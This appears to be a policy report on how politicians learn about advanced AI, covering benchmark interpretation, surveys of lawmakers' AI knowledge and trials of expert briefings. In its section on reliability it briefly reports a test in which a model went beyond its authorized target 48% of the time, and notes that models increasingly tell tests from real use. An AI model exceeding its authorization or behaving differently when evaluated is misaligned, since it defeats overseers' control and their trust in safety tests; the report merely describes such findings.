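# How political leaders learn about advanced AI: briefings, advisory bodies and dialogue with technologists and social scientists

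## What does a political leader need to understand about advanced AI?

Political leaders make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that range from which software a tax office may buy to whether companies must let outsiders test their most powerful systems. Few leaders have the time or training to assess the technology themselves, so they learn about it from civil servants, parliamentary researchers, scientific advisers, expert panels, companies and campaigners. Much of this information reaches them in a briefing, a meeting or document that has to inform an official about a subject within an hour or a few pages. In this report, "leaders" means heads of government, ministers and legislators. It also includes their staff, because they often read the long report and pick the two paragraphs that the minister will see.

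### The basic terms

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and research, instead of just one. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Developers build it using deep learning, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain for governments in the *International AI Safety Report*. A program works through huge amounts of text, images or other data, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so there is no specification an official could ask to see. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and even the developers understand the inner workings poorly. The main way to find out what a system can do is to try it.

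A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples from March 2025. Both companies have since released several stronger models.

An AI agent browses the web, fills in forms, or writes and runs code with limited human oversight. Its mistakes may therefore take effect before anyone checks its work, whereas a plain chatbot only gives answers, which a person can check before acting on them.

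People learn what advanced AI can do mainly by trying it out, so it matters how they test it. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, and some governments now run their own. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

Two terms for future systems also appear in speeches. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but Bommasani and colleagues use it to mean AI that equals or surpasses humans on almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

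### Four kinds of knowledge, and a fifth thing that is not knowledge

A leader may need to know what AI systems can do now, how fast that is changing, how reliable and controllable the systems are, and what happens when people and institutions use them. It is easy to confuse these questions in a briefing, and an expert on one often lacks expertise in another.

AI systems have uneven abilities, which Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". On evidence from before December 2025, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still stumbled over counting the objects in a picture. A minister will therefore learn more by asking whether a system can do a particular task, under particular conditions and at a particular cost, than by asking whether it is as clever as a person, though the answer may be out of date within months.

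Researchers can measure how fast AI has advanced by plotting past scores, but its future pace is a forecast, and well-informed people disagree about it. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. An adviser who presents only one of them gives a leader an incomplete picture.

Reliability and control are also technical questions, but a capable model may lack either. It may do a job only some of the time, or do something nobody asked for. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the new model never did. That is a large improvement on one test, which the company selling the model designed and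 ran. Good behaviour in tests also may not carry over to real use, because models have become more likely to tell the two apart, as Bengio and colleagues report.

Laboratory tests of a model cannot show what happens when people use it, such as whether staff check its work or whether firms stop hiring junior workers. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. They also describe "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. The engineer who built the model has no special authority on these social questions, though an economist or a sociologist might.

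Leaders also need to recognise value judgements, which evidence can inform but cannot make. Suppose a ministry is considering letting an AI agent decide benefit claims. Technologists can estimate the agent's error rate, and social scientists can study whether tired caseworkers would review its decisions or approve them without checking. The minister has to decide how many wrongful refusals the country should accept in exchange for faster payment, and an expert's opinion on that question deserves the same weight as any other citizen's.

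The mixture is harder to spot in drier material. A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, and Bommasani and colleagues discuss setting that threshold by the amount of computation behind a model or by its number of users. The choice depends on the law's purpose, though it looks like a question for engineers. A computation threshold suits a law aimed at rare, severe harms from the most powerful models, while a user threshold suits one aimed at ordinary harms that reach many people. Bommasani and colleagues recommend deciding the purpose first.

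Deciding when to act also involves a value judgement. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Research can narrow the uncertainty, but a cabinet still has to decide which of the two mistakes it would rather make.

### Why trying a chatbot is a poor guide

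A minister who wants a personal impression of AI will probably open a chatbot and ask it something. This is worth doing, but it is a misleading way to judge what AI can do, because it can make AI seem either more or less capable than it is.

The chatbot a minister uses may not be running the best model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents one model for the hardest projects and another for everyday work, and somebody who asks for help with a speech may well be using the second. The strongest model may not be on sale at all. In August 2026 OpenAI was still testing GPT-6 Astra internally, so a minister who formed a view of the company's technology that month based it on older models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in a post quoted on the podcast Barely Possible that GPT-6 Astra's abilities in cyberattack and defence meant a general release needed a little longer.

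A model's performance also depends on the software around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between steps, and what happens when the record of its work grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares results for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one set of puzzle games. In the benchmark's official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part was dropped. It scored 13.3%. When OpenAI's staff let it keep its reasoning and had the software summarize old material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the mechanism is easy to understand, since a person who had to work out the rules again at every turn would also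 play badly.

A casual user can easily underestimate AI, but test scores often overstate its practical value because benchmark tasks leave out much of the mess of real work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, led or came close to leading on a long list of benchmarks, yet most user feedback was negative. The model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

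In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the psychologist Gary Marcus had made a related complaint about the first Astra. He said people were committing the fallacy of composition by taking an impressive part for an impressive whole. A minister who catches a chatbot in one silly error and concludes that the technology is hype makes the same mistake.

### How a briefing goes out of date

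The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how quickly a correct briefing can become wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to discover the rules, work out what counts as winning, and then win. Humans can solve 100% of the games in the sense that ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them solved completely.

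The scoring rewards finishing each level in few moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI system takes *a* moves, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes ten times as many moves as the baseline scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and an unfinished level scores zero.

In March 2026 the best of four frontier models scored 0.5%. A system that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, at the human baseline, would have scored nearly 7%. That spring, an official could truthfully have told a minister that people could learn these unfamiliar games and the world's best AI systems could not. The table shows what followed.

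| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | no figure |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The spring briefing was badly wrong within six months, but the mistake was understandable, because the people who built the test had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than humans even when it won. In September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its memory features on, had used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

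The two November figures measure different things. In the standard setup, every company's model uses the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes down, so the 70.3% shows how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with its rivals on equal terms. With the adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move, and software condenses the history when it gets long. The 100% therefore measures how well the model plays with the setup its maker designed for it.

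Either could mislead a minister. A system that finished every level with about 19% more moves than the baseline would score 70.3%, so the score need not mean that the model failed three games in ten. Nor need it mean that the model does worse than a typical person, because the baseline is a good player. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier. A minister who took 70.3% as the limit of what the model can do would be planning for a weaker system than the one customers can use.

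The 100% score could lead to bigger mistakes. OpenAI had already declared the "AGI era" based on September's 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize, which built the test, declined to call the model AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the real world. The score also doesn't prove that OpenAI has the best model. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%.

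It would also be rash to treat the result as a forecast about jobs. The September run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one they completed, though these prices may change.

This ability may not be confined to a handful of rich companies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access, and scored 75.56 on the benchmark's public competition leaderboard. Frieder designed the system specifically for this test, so its score isn't comparable with the others in the table. The result still matters to a minister designing a policy that assumes the ability will stay inside three or four firms.

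A score in a briefing is of little use without its date and test setup. I would put the human comparison next, because the ARC-AGI-3 numbers are most misleading there.

### Kinds of adviser, and what leaders do with advice

Leaders get figures like these from people with different aims. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles such people can play, using the example of a visitor who asks where to eat in an unfamiliar town. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant, while an honest broker lays out the options and lets the visitor choose. A pure scientist offers general findings on nutrition and takes no interest in the decision, and a science arbiter only answers the visitor's factual questions.

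Pielke thought democracies need advocates, but he objected to those who pose as neutral experts, which he called stealth issue advocacy. In its post about the two settings, OpenAI advocates openly, and it ends by recommending that people compare models using the settings that raised its own score. Its argument was still reasonable, and by September ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled. An honest broker would have given a minister both scores and explained the gap, whereas OpenAI alone would have supplied only the higher score and a purist about testing only the lower.

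Single advisers find that role hard to sustain, and Pielke thought groups with varied views were better placed to fill it. The *International AI Safety Report* comes close in form because more than 100 experts contributed to it and it makes no policy recommendations. The California report, by Bommasani and colleagues, fits the role only partly, since it argues for no particular bill but favours some instruments, including whistleblower protection and third-party testing.

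Leaders' uses of advice vary as much as their advisers do. In "The Many Meanings of Research Utilization" (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven senses in which policymakers "use" research. In the one most people imagine, a study solves a defined problem and officials act on it. In another, politicians use research to support positions they already hold. Weiss thought a third sense, "enlightenment", was probably the most common. In this sense, ideas from research gradually influence how officials think about a problem, often without anyone being able to name the study. Later writers usually call this conceptual use.

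ARC-AGI-3 illustrates all three. A legislator could write a benchmark score into a bill as the trigger for a safety review. A minister could cite the 100% figure to support a subsidy the cabinet had agreed months before. Or a minister could forget every number but keep the habit of asking, whenever somebody quotes a score, what setup produced it and when. Only that habit would still be useful after the next model release, but it is also the hardest of the three for an evaluator to detect, because it leaves no trace in a statute or a vote.

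## How well do politicians understand AI today?

In the few surveys on the question, only a minority of politicians said they understood AI well enough. But the best of those surveys dates from 2023, and all of them measured how informed politicians feel, which may differ from how informed they are. A minister may be confident but wrong, or worried despite having read a great deal. Politicians also need to know whom to ask, and for someone with an hour to spare, that may matter more than what they already know.

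### What officials say about themselves

The most detailed survey covers local government in the United States. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit polling organisation, drew random samples, and 524 officials completed the survey in spring 2022 and another 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, in November 2022.

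Over the two waves, 30% of the officials agreed that they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position now, and 52% disagreed (the body of the paper gives 54%). They could choose a neutral answer but not "don't know". The officials also had less reason to study AI because 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about it in the next few years.

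"Don't know" was a common answer when Hatz and colleagues asked what AI would do between 2025 and 2050:

| Effect of AI on | "Don't know" |
|---|---|
| International conflict | 26% |
| The probability of a great power war | 24% |
| The US economy | 22% |
| Bias and discrimination | 21% |
| Inequality | 20% |

These rates are a poor measure of ignorance. Hatz and colleagues point out that such forecasts are hard even for experts, and someone who declines to predict the chance of war in 2050 may still understand AI well. It is arguably odder that about three-quarters of these town and county officials did pick an answer.

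Between the two survey waves, the share of officials who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Hatz and colleagues concluded that the increased attention to AI had not made officials feel better prepared. Officials can reasonably want rules for something they don't understand, but whoever writes those rules needs to understand it. The two waves used different samples, so they can't show whether individual officials changed their minds.

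These answers are dated, because the officials gave them before AI agents were in wide use. The answers also may not apply to state legislators, members of Congress or politicians abroad.

The nearest British equivalent is just as old. In May 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 108 members of parliament (MPs) for Appraise, a non-profit advocacy group for AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about it. At least a fifth of MPs surveyed were therefore optimistic about AI without feeling they understood its implications. The 2024 general election replaced about half of the House of Commons, and no later survey of MPs seems to have repeated the question.

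More recent work on US state legislatures looks at lawmakers' backgrounds instead of their confidence. *Report Release* (Shields and Agbo Eje, 2026) describes a Rutgers University project that updated a database of state legislators with expertise in science, technology or health care. Very few legislators had any background in AI. A lawmaker's background is only indirect evidence of how well they understand AI, because people can learn later. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) mentions Don Beyer, a 76-year-old congressman from Virginia who went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning. Expertise can also become outdated, so an engineer who left the field thirty years ago may know little about current models.

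### An estimate from a campaign group

ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants governments to regulate the most advanced AI systems because it thinks they could cause human extinction. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Roughly a third were MPs, a third were members of the House of Lords, and a third sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot for basic tasks, such as help with a speech, and their staff knew slightly more about AI than they did.

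García Martínez's estimate is plausible and newer than the surveys, but it is weaker evidence. CivicPulse picked names at random, whereas García Martínez met only people who agreed to a meeting. Parliamentarians who felt lost may have been more likely to accept a 45-minute explanation, which would make the estimate too pessimistic. Or those who accepted may have been the ones already interested in AI, whom García Martínez approached first, in which case the rest of Parliament would know even less. Nobody can tell which effect was larger. García Martínez had briefed twice as many lawmakers by the time of a follow-up post, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, but the larger group has the same problem because it also includes only people who agreed to meet.

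García Martínez also judged the parliamentarians' familiarity from conversation, without published criteria, so a colleague in the same room might have judged it differently. The officials in the American survey, by contrast, all read the same sentence and chose their own answer. As an advocate, García Martínez has a stake in the result, since a finding that lawmakers know little about AI risk supports the case for ControlAI's work. None of this implies dishonesty, but an MP who knew the arguments about extinction and thought them wrong could easily come across as someone who hadn't heard them.

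One advantage of meetings over questionnaires is that people say what they think in their own words. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company were building an AI system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. A question about confidence would never have revealed that belief.

A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez describes this view as relatively common. The staffer was judging all of ChatGPT by one minor use. Senator John Fetterman judged AI as a whole by Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant. He told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that Siri kept calling his chief of staff when he wanted to call his wife, so he didn't expect AI to become anybody's overlord. He was presumably half joking, but people do judge AI this way.

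### What lawmakers use chatbots for

Many politicians now have experience using AI in their work. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes an anonymous poll of the Ohio General Assembly dated 2 March 2026. Most of the 40 members who responded used AI in their legislative work and believed it made them more efficient. They were less sure about policy, with 38% undecided on whether government should use AI more and 39% undecided on whether students should use it for schoolwork.

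The assembly has 132 members, so fewer than a third took part. The percentages by party fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 73% of Democrats who wanted federal regulation were only eleven people. Indecision also does not show a lack of understanding, since a legislator who had read all the research on AI and homework might well be undecided.

Members of Congress vary widely in how much they use AI. More than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Otterbein and colleagues that they had never or rarely used it. They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee ("Heavens no"), and James Risch, who chairs Foreign Relations. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI". Senator John Hickenlooper, however, uses it for everything and could hardly believe that any senator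 didn't. The reporters spoke to whoever would talk to them, so these interviews can't show what percentage of politicians use AI.

Some of the survey answers may also be wrong, because respondents might not recognise AI when they use it. Senator Susan Collins told NOTUS in 2025 that the closest she came to using an AI tool was her phone's spelling suggestions, and that she didn't know whether those counted.

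Congressional staff use chatbots more than members do. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and aides. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are now in use. Aides use chatbots to draft amendments, sort constituents' letters and prepare questions for hearings. Members mostly ask for facts. Mike Flood, a Republican congressman working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. Most of those interviewed didn't know the rules on using chatbots.

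State legislators have fewer staff and rely on chatbots more. In KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, lawmakers said they used chatbots to summarise a bill before a vote or get quick background on an unfamiliar issue. The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February. Nationally, the share of state legislative staff who used AI at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures survey cited in The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026).

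Some evidence from Britain doesn't rely on politicians reporting their own AI use. Researchers ran AI-detection software on about 4,200 parliamentary motions and concluded that MPs' use of AI had quadrupled in four years, according to Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026). None of the MPs had disclosed using it. However, detection software makes mistakes, and it can only detect AI that helped write the text, not AI consulted beforehand.

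### Does using a chatbot teach a politician about AI?

American politicians disagree about whether they need to use AI to regulate it. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, told Otterbein and colleagues that lawmakers must understand what AI can do before they decide what to do about it. Congressman Frank Pallone, who thinks he has never used AI, said through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should control it.

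Pallone has a point about harms. A legislator learns about job losses or fraud from studies and constituents, and an afternoon with a chatbot would add little. But what AI can do changes within months, unlike the well-known effects of heroin. A lawmaker who never looks at AI firsthand has to rely on someone else's account each time its capabilities change.

Politicians learn some of the ways chatbots fail by using them regularly. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican in the Kansas House, has learned that chatbots invent things most often when he asks about case law. Senator Tim Kaine has noticed that an AI tool often summarizes his email chains incorrectly. Both spotted the errors because they could compare the answers with something they knew or could look up.

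Lawmakers turn to chatbots largely for subjects they don't know, where they are least likely to notice a mistake. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives, and compared it to talking to an expert. He rightly added that he couldn't know whether the answers were completely correct, but he can't check them while driving.

Some AI answers are easier to check than others. A congressman can quickly look up the 1978 unemployment rate in official statistics, but can only check a summary of a long bill by reading the bill, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative, told The Economist that he sometimes runs the same prompt ten or a hundred times to find the right answer. This would expose random guessing, but if the model has learned a common error, Roe may get the same wrong answer a hundred times and trust it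 more.

Even a careful user mostly sees AI answer questions and tidy prose. The Senate permits Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini but bars its members from all but the most basic AI tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026). A senator who follows the rules may never see an AI agent carry out a long task, though some aides have. One Republican aide gave Claude years of contacts and text messages and had it build a self-updating database of every reporter he had dealt with. He has probably seen more of what current systems can do than most of the members who will vote on AI legislation.

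The best available evidence on false confidence comes from the public. In a spring 2026 poll of New York residents, the Siena Research Institute (2026) found that 97% of people who used chatbots at least weekly called themselves very or somewhat familiar with them, compared with 32% of people who never used them. Frequent users can reasonably claim to be familiar with chatbots, but a legislator may mistake that familiarity for an understanding of AI in general, including its effects on employment or the security of a power grid. No study appears to have tested politicians before and after they took up chatbots, so how often this happens is unknown.

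### Measuring knowledge instead of confidence

Researchers could test what politicians know about AI, as they already do with the public. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) describes a test that scores people's answers instead of asking them to rate themselves. Among the roughly 500 people who took it, those with a university degree averaged 31.0 points and those without averaged 26.9. Age made no difference to scores. That is a reason for caution when reporters list the ages of senators who don't use AI, although results from the public may not apply to senators.

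*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a public opinion survey, asked respondents three factual questions, to which the answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, and counted them as highly knowledgeable only if they got all three right. A politician who reads a newspaper could pass that test and still mistake a benchmark score for the limit of what a model can do. A better test for legislators would show them a claim about AI that omits the date and the test setup, and check whether they notice. If they also rated their own confidence, researchers could estimate how many politicians are overconfident and how many are underconfident.

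Even less is known about whether politicians know whom to ask about AI. For example, they would need to know that a question about wages should go to a labour economist, not the company selling the software, and have an economist they could call. The closest evidence is the 2023 survey of MPs. The news site Verdict reported that 69% lacked confidence in existing regulators on AI, and that fewer than one in ten thought the regulators had the necessary skills. These findings don't show whether the MPs knew of anyone better to ask.

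Some legislators have started to use AI chatbots in their work. A congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write questions for them, an aide told the Post. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, told The Economist that she uses AI to check lobbyists' claims while they testify and has caught some of them lying. This may be a real help to a legislator with hardly any staff. The subcommittee's witness list is harder to judge, because that would take someone who already knew the field.

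## Do expert briefings change what lawmakers know or do?

Experiments show that expert information can change what lawmakers read, which bills they support and how their staff regard research, though the effects are usually modest. It is much less clear whether the information leaves lawmakers better informed, because the experiments mostly counted clicks, signatures and phrases, and did not test what anyone had learned.

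The most useful evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the information, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. García Martínez's briefings of UK parliamentarians had no comparison group, so nobody can tell what they would have done without the briefings.

### Emails about AI

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested ways of interesting lawmakers in AI policy. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021 and invited them to a webinar that December. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave factual information about AI with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website.

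An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

These are relative increases, so the number of additional offices depends on how many responded to the control email. If the three kinds of message went to equal numbers of offices, each reached about 2,430. If 5% of the control offices engaged, or about 120, expert information would have brought in 34 more offices than the control email, and stories 41 more. With a control rate of 20%, the gains would be about 136 and 165. At the 5% rate, the think tank would have sent about 70 fact-sheet emails for each additional office that responded. That is little effort for an organisation looking for an audience,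 but most offices would still not have responded.

Clicking on a link or attending a webinar also doesn't show that someone understood the material. An aide can close a fact sheet seconds after opening it, and a webinar attendee may misunderstand what was said. The control email offered less to a curious reader, so some of the increase may be only because people would rather click on a link about AI than one about a think tank.

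In their account of the trial, Schiff and Schiff report that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, although the poorly resourced ones arguably need outside information most. More encouragingly, legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond. The trial took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI may have stood out more than it would now.

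Later trials on other subjects complicate the finding about stories. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five trials in which Pennsylvania State University researchers emailed fact sheets about substance use to federal and state policymakers who had already worked on the issue or spoken about it. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. In the first two, policymakers clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. In the later trials, the sender told somebody else's story, and policymakers opened the emails, replied and clicked less often.

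The story of Robert Williams's arrest was also about someone else, so the different results may reflect what each study compared stories with. A story can be much better than no information without adding anything to a good fact sheet. Schiff and Schiff compared stories with an email that contained almost nothing about AI, whereas the control group at Penn State already had the fact sheet.

How lawmakers respond to information can also depend on their party. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators of both parties responded as well to the ethical aspects of AI as to the economic ones. But Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, found that economic evidence and local figures affected Democrats' and Republicans' engagement differently when the subject was childhood adversity.

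Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, studied whether emailed research summaries changed what state legislators wrote in public. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers sent short summaries to 3,034 legislators on health committees, up to 75 each over about a year, and sent none to another 1,016. Legislators who received the emails published 24% more COVID-related social media posts containing research language than those who did not. They mentioned technical matters such as statistical methods in 67% more posts, but wrote 31% fewer posts about creating or spreading new knowledge.

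The researchers detected these posts by searching for phrases such as "data shows" and "evidence-based". A legislator can write "data shows" in front of a false claim, so the count does not measure accuracy. The replies may have mattered more than the posts. Each mailing led on average to two substantial contacts, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify. That is few for a list of 3,000 legislators and their staff, but 75 mailings at that rate would produce about 150 contacts.

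### Fifteen minutes about a bill

In-person briefings have changed which bills lawmakers support. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) tested them on real bills in a Southern US state legislature. Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, had offered to work unpaid for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs (Niskanen Center podcast, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, 2022). He prepared briefings on 16 bills, and a lottery picked four of them for each of 76 legislators. He spent about 15 minutes with each legislator, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. He told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

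One bill concerned scholarships for students training as military officers. The state stopped paying once a student had taken a certain number of credits, and military courses counted towards the limit, so these students could lose two semesters of support. Zelizer's one-page report explained the problem, the proposed exemption and its cost of at least $200,000 a year.

Zelizer measured whether legislators cosponsored the bills, which means publicly signing on as supporters. They did so in 8.1% of the 912 cases where he had not briefed them on a bill and in 13.5% of the 304 cases where he had, a relative increase of more than 60%. After three weeks of meetings, the briefed cases yielded 41 signatures, compared with about 25 expected without briefings. That is roughly one extra signature for every 20 times he explained a bill.

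The briefings probably did more than remind busy legislators that the bills existed. Zelizer looked separately at bills that reached the floor, which every legislator would have heard of by then, and found that the briefings raised support for those by 5.8 percentage points and for the rest by 5.2. But he never asked legislators any questions about the bills, and a person can sign on after a pleasant conversation without remembering much of it.

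Greater support for a bill does not show that legislators judged it better. The best hint about judgement comes from a bill that contained a serious drafting error when Zelizer briefed legislators on it. Of the legislators he did not brief, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 percentage points lower among those he briefed. Zelizer finds this reassuring because legislators who learned of a flaw became warier.

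The timing makes this result less reassuring. The sponsor corrected the error after the briefings but before the vote, so the briefed legislators who withheld support did so after the flaw had been fixed. They may have had other doubts, or they may have been acting on outdated information. The numbers are also very small. The percentages are consistent with a group of 21 briefed legislators, five of whom did not vote for the bill, when one or two would have been normal. Zelizer warns against relying on a single bill that he selected afterwards.

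The briefings made legislators who often supported the sponsor's other bills much more likely to sign, but hardly changed those who rarely did. The published version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), describes this widening gap as polarisation. If AI briefings work the same way, an expert who reports persuading several legislators may have met only those who were already close to agreeing.

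### The same facts from a lobbyist

Who does the explaining also seems to matter. Zelizer returned to the same legislature in 2016 and used a lottery to assign some legislators to the caucus staffer and others to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues. Both gave the same information in person. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports this trial and three trials in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators at a time and asked them to tweet support for education funding.

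| Trial | Who gave the information | Support without it | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Caucus staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| South, 2016 | Citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| North, 2016 | A college's lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| North, 2017 | The same lobbyist | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| North, 2018 | Head of a trade association | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. The staffer's advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because the bills he briefed people on happened to be more popular. After adjusting for that, Camp and colleagues estimate his effect at about 4 percentage points.

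The conclusion is plausible, but these trials support it only weakly. The trial in the South compared one staffer with one advocate, so the gap might reflect the two people and not their jobs. The staffer was Zelizer, who had also been the staffer in the 2015 trial, so he had a year's practice and knew what the experiment was about. In the North, hardly any legislators tweeted. The 2016 figures correspond to six legislators without the information and three with it, and in 2018 nobody in either group tweeted. A briefing could have taught those legislators a good deal about student aid without making them want to post about it.

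Other experiments that Camp and colleagues cite also suggest that facts alone have little effect. In one, a phone call from an interest group's staffer did not make state legislators more likely to back the group's bill. In another, lobbying a legislator's aide changed the legislator's public position when the lobbyist took the aide out to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building. The dinner may have helped by giving them time to ask questions and judge each other, but the free meal may also have had an influence.

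Information can spread further once someone inside the legislature trusts it. Legislators in the Southern state shared office suites, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Zelizer combined his two years of data and estimated that briefing one legislator raised the officemate's support by about 60% as much as it raised the briefed legislator's. He had worked at a desk in one of those rooms, and he told the Niskanen Center that the assistants talked to each other all day. An expert who meets only a legislator's aide may therefore reach more people than it seems.

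### Arranging contact between researchers and Congress

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tried a program that lasted longer than a single meeting. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration involved 96 offices in the US Congress and 226 researchers, and it focused on child and family policy.

The project's staff began by asking congressional aides what their offices were working on and what evidence they needed. They then found researchers with the right expertise, trained them in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow, and introduced them to the aides. Offices could then ask for a fact sheet, testimony or comments on a draft bill. Researchers in the control group got a standard course on working with policymakers. Offices in the control group got publicly available research materials, so the trial compared arranged contact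 with written materials rather than with no information at all.

*Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, which drew on observation of the project and interviews with participants, reports that researchers at first had to attend training. Many couldn't find the time, so the organisers made it optional and replaced the live lectures with recordings, which most researchers didn't watch. Researchers and staff thought the in-person preparation session just before the meetings was the most helpful part. Some aides found the meetings confusing, and one suggestion was to send a list of topics beforehand so that the right person could come.

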